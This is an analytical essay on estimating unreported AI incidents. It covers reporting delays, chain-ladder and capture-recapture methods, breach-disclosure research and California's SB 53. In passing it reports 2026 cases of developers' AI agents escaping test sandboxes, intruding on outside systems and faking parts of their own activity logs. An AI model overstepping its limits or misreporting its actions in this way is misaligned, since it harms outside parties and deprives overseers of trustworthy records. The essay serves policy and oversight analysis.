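At the end of June an observer would have counted none of these cases, although at least seven had begun. At the end of July the count was two, one from April and one from July, and May and June looked quiet. By the end of September it was ten, and May had gone from no known cases to four, more than any other month. Wikimedia's announcement in October added a fifth. (Using OpenAI's partial disclosure of the first Hugging Face probing would move one of the September cases to August.)

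In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers didn't mean they had had no similar incidents. Meta confirmed one about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and Google confirmed three in September. None of the 12 cases involves the other developers KQED named. Those developers may have had no intrusions, may not have looked for any, or may not have published what they found.

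The chain ladder method would not work on this triangle, because May's count stayed at zero for the first four months and then rose to four. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method would give an estimate, but the analyst would have had to expect some intrusions in May before anyone had disclosed one.

None of the dated cases began after July. A real drop is plausible, because developers tightened their controls that month and OpenAI stopped work on the model most responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. However, cases from the spring took three to five months to be disclosed, so August could have had just as many incidents without any being disclosed by the end of October.

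The three undated cases can still be used. The tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI and Meta must have happened before it notified the developers in late July, so both cases date from July or earlier. Leaving them out would remove a sixth of the list and make the months before August appear to have had fewer incidents than they did.

The total depends on what counts as one incident. Counting Anthropic's and Google's incidents separately raises it from 12 to 16. The UK institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts, and counting each of those as well raises the total to 34. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, none of which officials processed, and also counting each application raises it to 53. An analyst interested in underlying failures could instead merge the four Irregular cases into one, which would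 lower the original 12 to 9. California's governor spoke of "dozens" of incidents in November, which may reflect a finer count, undisclosed cases, or both.

The list is incomplete even by its own criteria. Infosecurity Magazine reported another Anthropic incident on 10 September, and OpenAI mentioned in July that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI also disclosed on 20 July that a model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, though it is debatable whether that counts as misuse of an outside system.

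The cases in the table illustrate how late reporting distorts a count, but they can't be used to estimate the average or distribution of delays for other AI incidents. Only nine cases are dated, and five of those involve agents run by a single company in the same spring. The table also contains only incidents that someone found and chose to publish, so the longest delays are missing.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

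These disclosures were not made under California's SB 53. Cal OES receives the SB 53 reports, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". KQED explains that nobody died or was injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended that scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents. Governor Newsom's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. The first argument is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, which are common, and the state would learn little about AI from reports of them. But in the Hugging Face incident, a developer's own models attacked another company against the developer's intentions. A definition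 could cover such attacks without covering ordinary break-ins.

There may also be a case for reading SB 53 more broadly. METR's report found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but it came out later in August, so Snow could not have considered it at the hearing. The law covers some models that deceive their developers, with an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception may not apply. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

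State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

Under the law's present scope, an empty state register for July 2026 would be consistent with either full compliance or developers ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

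A wider definition would have sped up some of these reports. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied to all 12 cases, Google's report would have been due by mid-August, a month before the Journal's story, and OpenAI's report on Medicare by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The public would still have had to wait, because the state keeps the reports confidential. The deadline would not have sped up reporting of the RubyGems case, because OpenAI's staff didn't know about it until outsiders found it.

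## Why estimates fail when developers control disclosure

In 2026 Google disclosed three intrusions by its models because a newspaper asked about them, and Anthropic found its own because OpenAI had announced a different one. The timing depended on outside events, so these delays are a poor guide to how long the next intrusion will take to be found or disclosed.

The chain ladder works only if new incidents become known with the same pattern of delays as old ones. The delay must not depend on anything that differs between them, such as how bad the incident was, what the developer would lose by disclosing it, or what other companies have just disclosed.

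Estimates can still be accurate when reporting delay depends on an incident's severity. If serious incidents always take a year to emerge and always make up a fifth of the total, the development factors already account for them. The estimates go wrong when the mix of incidents changes, when developers change their disclosure habits, or when an incident that a developer withholds never becomes public.

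### Holding back the worst incidents

Suppose a register eventually receives reports of 80 minor and 20 serious incidents from each quarter. Half of the minor reports arrive in the first quarter, but only a tenth of the serious ones do, because developers hold those back. That makes 42 early reports out of 100, so the analyst divides each first count by 0.42 to estimate the quarter's total.

Now serious incidents double to 40, which raises the true total by 20%, to 120. The first count rises by only two, to 44, so the estimate rises by 5%, to 105. The newest reports also make incidents seem less serious than they are, because 4 of the 44 concern serious incidents, compared with a third of all incidents that occurred.

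Companies seem to withhold information about the worst cyberattacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015 that the companies disclosed themselves with those they kept quiet about until an outsider found out. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company's own disclosure and 3.56% in the month after an outsider's discovery.

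Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, so the share prices alone don't prove that the hidden attacks were worse. The hidden attacks also scored higher on an index based on the type of data, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach, but the gap is modest (4.9 against 4.3 on a ten-point scale). The sample has only 47 hidden attacks and leaves out all those that nobody discovered.

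The companies that hid attacks had fewer stock analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. If outside scrutiny discourages hiding, frontier AI developers should hide less than most companies, though the reporters and researchers who watch them closely can't see their logs.

### Waiting for a busy news day

Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, investigated whether companies announce data breaches on days when the press is busy with other news. They used the Wall Street Journal to measure how much competing news there was on each day from 2008 to 2018. They then looked at the part companies could have predicted, such as the news on days when many firms publish quarterly results, because companies can't plan around surprises.

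When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The effect was stronger for severe breaches and for those with internal causes. The timing also seems to have reduced companies' losses. The median loss in market value was $347 million on a day with average news pressure and $85 million on a day when it was one standard deviation higher.

The 4.44% increase in leak announcements on busy news days is good evidence that timing depends on content, but its effect on a quarterly triangle is small. The sample in Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022) has more than 8,000 leaks, or about two a day, so the increase is roughly one additional announcement for every eleven busy days. Moving a report by a week affects the triangle only if the report crosses the end of a quarter. If companies move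 reports this way every quarter, the shift becomes part of the normal delay pattern.

An unusual delay causes larger errors than a typical one. If several developers hold their December announcements until January, the estimate made at the end of December is too low, and their late reports then make the next quarter's estimate too high.

Long deadlines give companies more room to time their disclosures to the news. US states gave companies 30 to 90 days to report a breach, and Foerderer recommends keeping this leeway as small as possible. California allows only 15 days for AI incidents, and a developer gains little by timing a confidential report to the news anyway. Timing has more effect on AI incident databases compiled from the press, because an incident announced on a busy news day may get no coverage and so never enter the database.

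### The advantage of not looking

A developer that hasn't discovered an incident has nothing to report and can't miss a reporting deadline. Good monitoring is also expensive. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it still asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation.

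Weak monitoring can make detection look fast. Suppose a developer keeps its logs for 90 days and reviews them every 180 days. If incidents occur evenly through the year, each review can find only the half that occurred in the last 90 days, because the developer has already deleted the evidence of the rest. The register would show an average time to detection of 45 days and a maximum of 90.

If the developer then keeps its logs for the full 180 days, the number of reports doubles and the average time to detection rises to 90 days, so better record-keeping looks like more incidents and slower detection. The chain ladder's estimate is too low before the change, and its rise afterwards does not reflect a real increase in incidents.

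### Deciding what counts: the SEC's four-day rule

A company can also avoid a report by concluding that an incident doesn't qualify. Listed US companies make this judgment under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that took effect on 18 December 2023. The rule requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important company news, if the incident is material (SEC, 2023).

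Companies have four business days to disclose an incident after they decide it is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must not delay that decision unreasonably, but they make it themselves, without an outside party.

The rule seems to have sped up disclosure. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05. The median time from detection to filing was 4.5 business days and the mean was 7.88. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026) found that companies have disclosed breaches far more quickly after discovery since the rule took effect, though their first filings were shorter and less specific. A legal duty can therefore shorten delays even when the company controls when the filing deadline starts to run.

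The count of incidents is much less reliable. In early 2024 many companies filed under Item 1.05 while stating that the incident had no material impact. On 21 May an SEC director asked companies to put such voluntary disclosures under a different heading, for example Item 8.01, "Other Events". The companies that Debevoise counted changed course quickly:

| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
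|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Companies disclosing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |
| Item 1.05, per month | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Either item, per month | 4.6 | 4.6 |

(Three companies used both items, and the last row counts each of them once.) An analyst who tracked only Item 1.05 would have reported a drop of almost two-thirds, even though the rate of disclosed incidents hadn't changed.

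The heading a company files under may not match the incident. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05, which is meant for material cybersecurity incidents, that hackers had stolen phone and text message records of nearly all its customers. SEC staff asked why it had used that item, since it hadn't yet decided whether the incident was material to its finances.

In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 292,984 filings by their content rather than their headings. The model tagged 309 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 as cybersecurity incidents, and only 48 of them used Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies disclosed about two-thirds of the tagged incidents under other items. A stronger model judged 73% of the tags correct across all types of event. Even if the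 cybersecurity tags had the same error rate and every mistake were outside Item 1.05, that item would still cover less than half of the incidents.

By May 2026, Debevoise's tracker listed 29 companies that had disclosed incidents under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five under both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Companies later found few of the voluntarily disclosed incidents to be material. Most of those incidents may have been minor, or companies may have judged materiality in their own favor, and readers cannot tell which from the filings. The SEC had not yet penalized anyone for filing late under Item 1.05.

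Companies can also try to change the definition. In April 2026 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. Their joint letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), argues that older rules already cover material incidents. It also asks the SEC to remove "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" from the definition of an incident, on the grounds that nobody knows which attacks belong together. The complaint about the wording is fair, but deleting the phrase could exclude small attacks that add up to something serious.

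OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition when it asked for a stronger SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on public wikis would probably not qualify.

When developers read a disclosure rule narrowly, they lower the ultimate count, which is the total number of incidents that will ever be reported. The chain ladder may predict this total correctly, but the total understates how many incidents occurred, and a switch to a narrower reading looks like an improvement in safety. Discretion may also tempt managers to exploit undisclosed information. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more inclined to trade on undisclosed attacks where disclosure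 depended on their judgment than where state law clearly required it.

### When a rival goes first

The study of hidden attacks also offers a possible explanation for why disclosures come in clusters. In its model, investors who hear nothing from a company still mark down its shares a little, by the probability that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. A manager discloses an attack only if disclosure would cost less than that markdown.

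The researchers use share prices to estimate the probability investors assign to an attack when companies disclose it. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cutoff, the cutoff is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% loss for hidden attacks gives 40%, so managers disclose when investors already think there is a 40% chance of an attack.

The same model can show what a rival's disclosure might do. Suppose that damage is spread evenly between zero and some worst case, and that outsiders put the probability of a hidden incident at p. The average hidden damage is then halfway between the cutoff and the worst case, so:

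**cutoff = p × (cutoff + worst case) / 2**

which gives a cutoff of p/(2 − p) times the worst case. At p = 20%, companies disclose the mildest 11% of their incidents. If a rival's announcement raises p to 60%, they disclose the mildest 43%. Reports nearly quadruple and become more serious on average, although nothing has happened to the incidents themselves. The model leaves out fines and the chance that an outsider finds the incident anyway, so these percentages are only an illustration.

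A rival's announcement can also prompt an honest company to search its logs, as it did in Anthropic's case. Whatever the motive, the chain ladder's estimate is too low before the announcement and too high just after it. Suppose a quarter will eventually have 25 reports, of which 10 would normally arrive immediately. If the announcement raises that 10 to 20, multiplying by the usual factor of 2.5 gives 50, twice the correct number. Older incidents reported at the same time then distort the later development factors, as a carmaker's released backlog does.

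### 100 incidents or 200

A register that eventually receives 80 reports could reflect 100 incidents with a reporting propensity of 80%, or 200 with a propensity of 40%. More detailed data from the register wouldn't help to choose between them. If N is the number of incidents, p the propensity and βⱼ the share of reports that arrive in development period j, the triangle depends only on:

**expected reports in period j = N × p × βⱼ**

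With the earlier shares of 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, both cases give 32, 32, 12.8 and 3.2 expected reports. The random variation around these values can also be the same. If, in each case, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution and every incident has the same independent chance of being reported, the number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 80 in both cases.

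The same problem affects trends. If incidents double from 100 to 200 a quarter over two years while the reporting propensity falls from 80% to 40%, the register receives a steady 80 reports a quarter. Checks for a change in reporting delay find none. An analyst could publish a narrow range around 80 that is right for reports but misses the doubling in incidents.

The propensity to report probably also varies between incidents. Suppose that developers report 80% of 90 minor incidents and 20% of 10 serious ones. The register then holds 72 minor and 2 serious reports, so serious incidents make up under 3% of the reports but 10% of all incidents. Correcting the total by a single propensity wouldn't change the share estimated from the register.

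### Why the method still works on data breaches

Breached companies also decide when an investigation is over, whether the law applies and which day to send the letters. The evidence of withholding and strategic timing is about these same companies. Yet Avanzi and colleagues found delay patterns that insurers can use. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies a similar approach to 859 breaches collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, the nonprofit that also supplied Foerderer and Schuetz's data. If companies' control over disclosure doesn't ruin these estimates, worrying about it for AI may seem excessive.

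The estimates fail partly because they predict only the breaches that will be reported. That is much of what an insurer needs, because it mostly pays for breaches that come to light, but a regulator also needs to know about the ones that don't. The Bayesian study excludes breaches with delays longer than a year, so it can't show how well the method handles the ones that companies held back longest.

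Breach registers also have the advantage of pooling many companies, whose individual decisions tend to cancel out. Suppose that each company has a 20% chance of holding its reports back past the end of the quarter. If 1,000 companies have one report each, about 800 arrive on time, with a standard error of 13. Dividing by 0.8 gives a good estimate of the total. If four developers have 250 reports each, the same calculation goes badly:

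| Developers that hold back their reports | Probability | Reports on time | Estimate (true number: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| One | 41% | 750 | 938 |
| Two | 15% | 500 | 625 |
| Three or four | 3% | 250 or 0 | 313 or 0 |

The estimate never comes within 6% of the truth, and in more than a sixth of cases it is at least 37% too low.

That advantage is smaller than it seems, because the effects of companies' disclosure decisions cancel out only if companies decide independently. After the SEC statement of May 2024, companies moved in the same direction, and adding more companies would not have canceled out the shift. A register with thousands of reporters can also depend on a few of them, as in the medical device data, where three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports. And if almost all companies hide their worst incidents, the delay pattern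 can be very stable even though those incidents are missing.

Outsiders also limit what a breached company can hide, because victims may notice fraudulent charges and criminals sometimes have a reason to publicize a breach. Customers and card companies revealed the theft of card data from the US retailer Target before it confirmed the breach. LinkedIn acknowledged a breach after hackers published its encrypted passwords, hoping others would help crack them.

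A few developers may hold nearly all the evidence of some AI incidents, but not of others. In eight of the 12 intrusions of 2026, someone other than the organization running the agents went public first. Those agents had reached outside systems, where other people could find traces of them. But if a model deceives its developer's monitoring during internal use, the traces may exist only in the developer's logs, and there is no customer or criminal to reveal them.

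Data breaches are a reasonable comparison for AI incidents that have outside victims, but a poor one for incidents that stay inside a company. The comparison is worst for deception, the only kind of near miss that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report.

### Partial remedies

An analyst can start by building a separate triangle for each developer, so that one company's policy change doesn't alter the estimates for the others. But with five reports a quarter from four developers, each triangle would receive only about one report a quarter. The analyst would have to fit a common delay curve and allow each developer to report somewhat faster or slower, so each estimate would again depend partly on other companies' reports. Separate triangles also don't help estimate incidents at a developer that reports none.

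It also helps to separate incidents by who revealed them. Suppose developers revealed 40 incidents last year and outsiders revealed 10, while this year developers revealed 20 and outsiders again revealed 10. The total has fallen by 40%. If outsiders searched as hard as before, their steady count suggests that incidents may not have become rarer and that developers may be disclosing fewer of them.

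The two triangles aren't independent, because each incident is counted only under whoever reveals it first. If outsiders get faster, the developers' count falls even if the developers change nothing. Outsiders may also search harder after a scandal. Incidents that neither side reveals are missing from both triangles.

Detection dates would isolate the time the developer took to report, which is the part of the delay it can most easily adjust for strategic reasons. But companies supply these dates themselves. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, studied 250 incidents from 2010 to 2021 and found that insiders' share sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the company's stated discovery date. Extra sales accompanied 24% of the incidents, and insiders' sales did not rise in the same way at similar companies without an incident.

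A likely explanation is that some people at these companies knew about the incidents before the official discovery date. The evidence is indirect, so the 24% figure doesn't measure the share of false dates. Still, the signs of misreporting were stronger for severe incidents and for companies with a disclosure deadline, which have a reason to report a later discovery date if the deadline runs from discovery.

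A register could also include a field for the time of the first automatic alert, and an auditor could check it against the logs. Neither would help if the developer had no monitoring to raise an alert or had already deleted the logs.

To account for clusters, the analyst can add a shared shock to the model, a random multiplier for each calendar quarter that raises or lowers all developers' reports together. If the analyst expects 100 reports and the multiplier has a standard deviation of 30%, the shock contributes a standard error of 30, which combines with the Poisson error of 10 to give about 32. With 400 expected reports, the combined error is still about 30% of the expected count, because more reports don't average out a shock that affects them all.

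The wider range better reflects the uncertainty, but the 30% has to be estimated from past clusters, and the AI industry has had only one clear example, in the summer of 2026. Assuming a shared shock also doesn't show whether companies in the wave only reported incidents sooner or disclosed ones they would otherwise have hidden. If they only reported sooner, the next few quarters should be quiet; otherwise, they may not be.

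No adjustment to the delay can recover the propensity, so the analyst should publish a range of answers under stated assumptions. Suppose that the estimated ultimate count rises from 80 reports last year to 120 this year. The change in incidents then depends on the propensity in both years:

| Propensity last year | 40% this year | 60% this year | 80% this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +50% | 0% | −25% |
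| 60% | +125% | +50% | +13% |
| 80% | +200% | +100% | +50% |

If developers disclosed a constant share of incidents, a 50% rise in reports means a 50% rise in incidents, whatever that share was. If the share also grew by half, for example from 40% to 60%, incidents did not rise at all. This threshold is worth publishing because readers can then judge whether a new law or a scandal could have increased disclosure that much.

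The range for the level is even wider. In the four-quarter example, the chain ladder estimated that 135 incidents from the last quarter would eventually be reported, with a range of 100 to 170. If the propensity is between 40% and 80%, the actual number of incidents could be from 125 to 425. The analyst chose the 40% and 80% limits, and nothing in the register rules out a propensity of 10%, at which the 135 reports would represent 1,350 incidents.

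## Estimating incidents that are never reported

The chain ladder's ultimate count includes only incidents that someone will eventually report, so evidence about the rest has to come from outside the register. An analyst can compare places or years with different reporting rules, find a second list of incidents, or check a random sample of developers' logs.

### Comparing states with different laws

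US states wrote their breach notification laws differently, and Bisogni and colleagues used the differences to estimate how many breaches stay hidden. They took 1,502 publicly known breaches from 2014 and 2015, collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, and sorted them by state and sector. Their regression model has roughly this form:

**expected known breaches = number of firms × the sector's breach rate × the effect of each legal provision**

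The number of known breaches was 43% higher in states where the attorney general publishes companies' notices (the data were consistent with 7% to 93%). It was 34% higher where companies must also notify credit agencies (11% to 61%). Customers' right to sue and caps on fines made no detectable difference.

The researchers' model then predicted that the public would have known about 1,264 breaches in 2015, compared with the actual 781, if every state had had both of these provisions and none had excused companies that judged harm unlikely.

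Most of the additional breaches were already known to someone outside the company. Publication and notice to credit agencies account for a 46% increase, mostly from breaches that companies had already disclosed to customers or an authority. Removing the exemption adds only 17%, or about 130 breaches. A regulator with a confidential register would already have many of the first group on file, so in this respect the figure of 1,264 overstates how many breaches it is missing.

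In another respect the estimate is too low, because it leaves out breaches that companies never detected or illegally concealed. Bisogni and colleagues mention that Dutch companies reported 2,300 breaches in the first quarter of 2017, more than the estimate for the whole United States in a year. They suspect that Dutch companies over-report because their regulator doesn't publish the notices. Another possible explanation is that the American estimate is far too low.

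The model assumes that firms in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. It also assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, although the duty to notify depends on where its customers live. A company with customers in several states may follow the strictest law everywhere.

To check whether this mattered, the researchers reran the model without the finance and business sectors, which contain the most multistate companies. They write that the direction of the effects didn't change, but two effects change direction in the appendix. The effect of notifying an attorney general who doesn't publish the notices is one of them, though it was indistinguishable from zero in both versions. The other is the effect of the exemption, which goes from a 21% reduction in known breaches to an increase of about 2%, also indistinguishable from zero. The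 effect of publication shrinks to 28% and is no longer statistically significant, while the credit agency effect holds up better, at 24%.

The exemption's estimated effect may reverse because medical providers have to report under federal law even in states with the exemption. Still, the estimate depends largely on the companies whose location data is least reliable. It's plausible that companies use the exemption to avoid disclosing breaches, but the 17% figure isn't robust enough to use for AI.

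Repeating the study for AI would be difficult anyway, because it relied on dozens of states with different laws and many companies in each. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and will receive reports from the same few developers.

### Australia before and after mandatory reporting

Since 22 February 2018, organizations in Australia have had to notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) of data breaches likely to cause serious harm. OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019) counts 159 voluntary notifications in the year to March 2018 and 1,132 notifications, mandatory and voluntary, in the following year. This is an increase of 612%, not the 712% that OAIC reports and Avanzi and colleagues repeat, because 1,132 is 7.12 times 159.

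Nearly all of this rise probably came from organisations becoming more likely to report breaches. OAIC's *Annual report 2017–18* lists 114 voluntary notifications for the whole of 2016–17, fewer than ten a month. OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breaches Quarterly Statistics Report* (2018) lists 55 mandatory notifications in March 2018 and 90 in June. Each of the next three quarters brought between 215 and 262. It is very unlikely that breaches themselves multiplied within weeks of the law taking effect and then stopped growing.

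Notifications have grown slowly since then, by about 3% a year. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports 1,205 notifications for 2025, 25% more than the 964 mandatory ones in the first full year. Some of this growth may come from better reporting. Boag, a manager at the regulator, attributed the 2024 record partly to organizations getting better at detecting and reporting breaches.

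If breaches rose by 10% in the year the law took effect, the propensity to report them rose by a factor of 7.12/1.1, or about 6.5. Even if breaches had doubled, the propensity to report them would have risen by a factor of about 3.6.

The comparison also gives an upper limit on the share of breaches that companies used to report. They can't report more than 100% of their breaches now, so if breaches grew by 10%, they reported at most 15% beforehand. The real figure may be much lower, because they probably still don't report every breach.

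This calculation is rough, since voluntary and mandatory notifications don't cover quite the same breaches. Of the 1,132 notifications, 168 were still voluntary, usually because the breach was too minor or the organization wasn't covered by the law. The law also requires organizations to assess suspected breaches, so they may have detected more breaches as well as reported more of them.

California could provide a similar comparison for AI. It accepts voluntary reports about models too small for SB 53 to cover. If the legislature made those reports mandatory, the increase in reports would give a rough upper limit on the share of incidents that developers had been reporting voluntarily.

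### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked. **Capture-recapture** applies the same reasoning to lists. Suppose a register holds 60 incidents, an independent source holds 40, and 20 appear in both.

| | In the other source | Not in the other source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
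| In the register | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not in the register | 20 | 40 (estimated) | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The register holds 20 of the source's 40 incidents, so it presumably holds half of all incidents. If 60 is half, there were 120:

**total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120**

The lists together contain 80 different incidents, which leaves 40 in neither. A version of the formula that corrects for small counts gives a total of 118, with a rough 95% range of 90 to 146.

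The analyst has to recognize when two entries describe the same incident. If the analyst misses five of the 20 matches, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 160. Adding five false matches to the 20 true ones would instead lower the estimate to 96.

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in the register is no more or less likely than any other to be in the second source. Publicity can easily break this assumption, because a newspaper story can put an incident in a public database and also lead the developer to report it. If that raises the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, even though there are still 120 incidents. The range also narrows to about 70 to 89, which makes the estimate look more precise even though it is less accurate.

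Lists can overlap too much even if neither influences the other. Suppose that 60 of the 120 incidents are conspicuous and 60 are obscure. The register has 48 of the conspicuous incidents and 12 of the obscure ones, while the source has 36 and 4. By chance, they would share about 29 conspicuous incidents and one obscure one, so the estimate is again about 80. Estimating each kind separately would solve this in principle, but the estimate for obscure incidents would be nearly worthless because it would rest on a single shared incident.

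*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on actions by AI agents, where the true number was known. Two logs recorded the actions, and the experiment repeatedly interrupted both at the same time. The method's 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and its estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of 316 to 353. The logs had lost many of the same actions, so their overlap made them look more complete than they were.

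### Adding a third list

A third list can help if it misses incidents for different reasons than the first two. Suppose that publicity has raised the overlap between the register and a news database to 30 incidents, as before, and that outside researchers independently find 40% of all incidents.

| | Found by researchers | Not found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In both the register and the database | 12 | 18 |
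| In the register only | 12 | 18 |
| In the database only | 4 | 6 |
| In neither | 20 | ? |

The researchers found 40% of the incidents in each of the first three rows. If they also found 40% of those in the last row, that row has 50 incidents, of which 30 are on no list. Adding these to the 90 known incidents gives the correct total of 120.

Statisticians usually do this with a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of effects. Terms for pairs of lists allow the two lists to overlap more or less than they would by chance. With three lists there are seven known cells, enough to estimate an effect for each list and each pair. Estimating the eighth cell, for incidents on no list, requires assuming that the relationship between any two lists doesn't depend on the third, and the data can't test that assumption.

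In Theodoro's experiment, the extra list was a record of what the agents had changed in the system by the end. The estimate compared this record with the two logs combined, and its range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

The method can still fail without warning. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end record couldn't show. The range was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number less than a fifth of the time. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a kind of harm that developers tend to hide and outsiders find hard to see.

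If no list is clearly independent, an analyst can estimate a minimum instead. The safest minimum is the number of distinct incidents across all the lists, which is 80 in the original example and is correct as long as the reports were matched correctly. If the lists tend to share more incidents than they would by chance, the two-list estimate is also a minimum, apart from random error.

An analyst can then calculate how much a given amount of dependence would add. The odds ratio compares the odds of being in the second source for incidents inside and outside the register, and a value of 1 means that the lists are independent. The estimated number on neither list is:

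**missing incidents = odds ratio × (register only × source only) / both**

In the original example, an odds ratio of 1 gives 40 missing incidents, 2 gives 80 and 3 gives 120, for totals of 120, 160 and 200. In the publicity example the true odds ratio is 5, which is why the ordinary estimate was only 10 missing incidents when there were 50. Publishing estimates for several odds ratios at least shows readers how much the result depends on assuming independence.

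### Where a second list of AI incidents could come from

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are the easiest lists to obtain, but both rely on the news. Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's editor, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those stories to the database. The database tends to miss minor incidents and overrepresent prominent ones.

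A count based on press reports can be a poor guide to the trend in incidents, as California's mandatory collision reports for self-driving cars show. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found no more than four incidents a month in the AI Incident Database between 2019 and early 2025, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage did little to improve it.

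The gap exists partly because the database isn't limited to California. Monthly counts of zero to four are also so noisy that the correlation would be weak even if journalists covered a constant share of crashes. But the shifts in the state's data in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 are absent from the database, so multiplying the press count by a fixed number would not recover the real pattern.

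Using the two news-based collections as a pair of lists would be a mistake, because both would miss any incident that no journalist heard about. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) counts 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database, 7,027 in the OECD monitor and 1,478 in a third collection, AIAAIC. All three draw on the news media, so an incident that made headlines could easily be in all of them. Their overlap can help estimate how many publicized incidents they missed, but not how many incidents never became public.

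Matching entries across these collections is also difficult. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help merge them into 9,001 incidents. The model had to keep two records separate when the match was uncertain, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture the missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

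Matching news reports with a state register will be harder still. More than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth, so the company's name often can't be used to match them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes harms with no clear start date and near-identical failures that news reports lump together. The register is confidential, so only the state office can attempt the match, and the office would first have to remove the many news incidents that the law doesn't cover.

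A database filled from company disclosures isn't independent of a register filled by the same companies. Suppose editors add 20 incidents from developers' announcements to the database's original 40, and the register already holds all 20. The database now has 60 incidents and the overlap is 40, so the estimate falls from 120 to 60 × 60 / 40 = 90 and becomes less accurate.

Bisogni and colleagues collected 430 breach notification letters published by four attorneys general in 2014 and found 311 of them, or 72%, in the Identity Theft Resource Center's list. The Center takes breaches from those attorneys general's websites, so the overlap mostly shows how thoroughly it copied them and is not a good estimate of the share of all breaches on the list. To avoid this problem, an AI database should record who first revealed each incident, and an analyst should use only the incidents that outsiders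 found on their own.

Other sources depend less on the news, but each has its own bias:

| Source | Incidents it is likely to contain | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Harm that people notice and connect with AI | Too low if complaints push the developer to report |
| Insurers | Expensive losses that a policy covers | Too low if companies that file claims also tend to report |
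| Whistleblowers | Incidents that a company kept quiet | Too high, because few will be in the register |
| Outside researchers | Incidents that leave traces on public systems | Too low if publication forces the developer to report |

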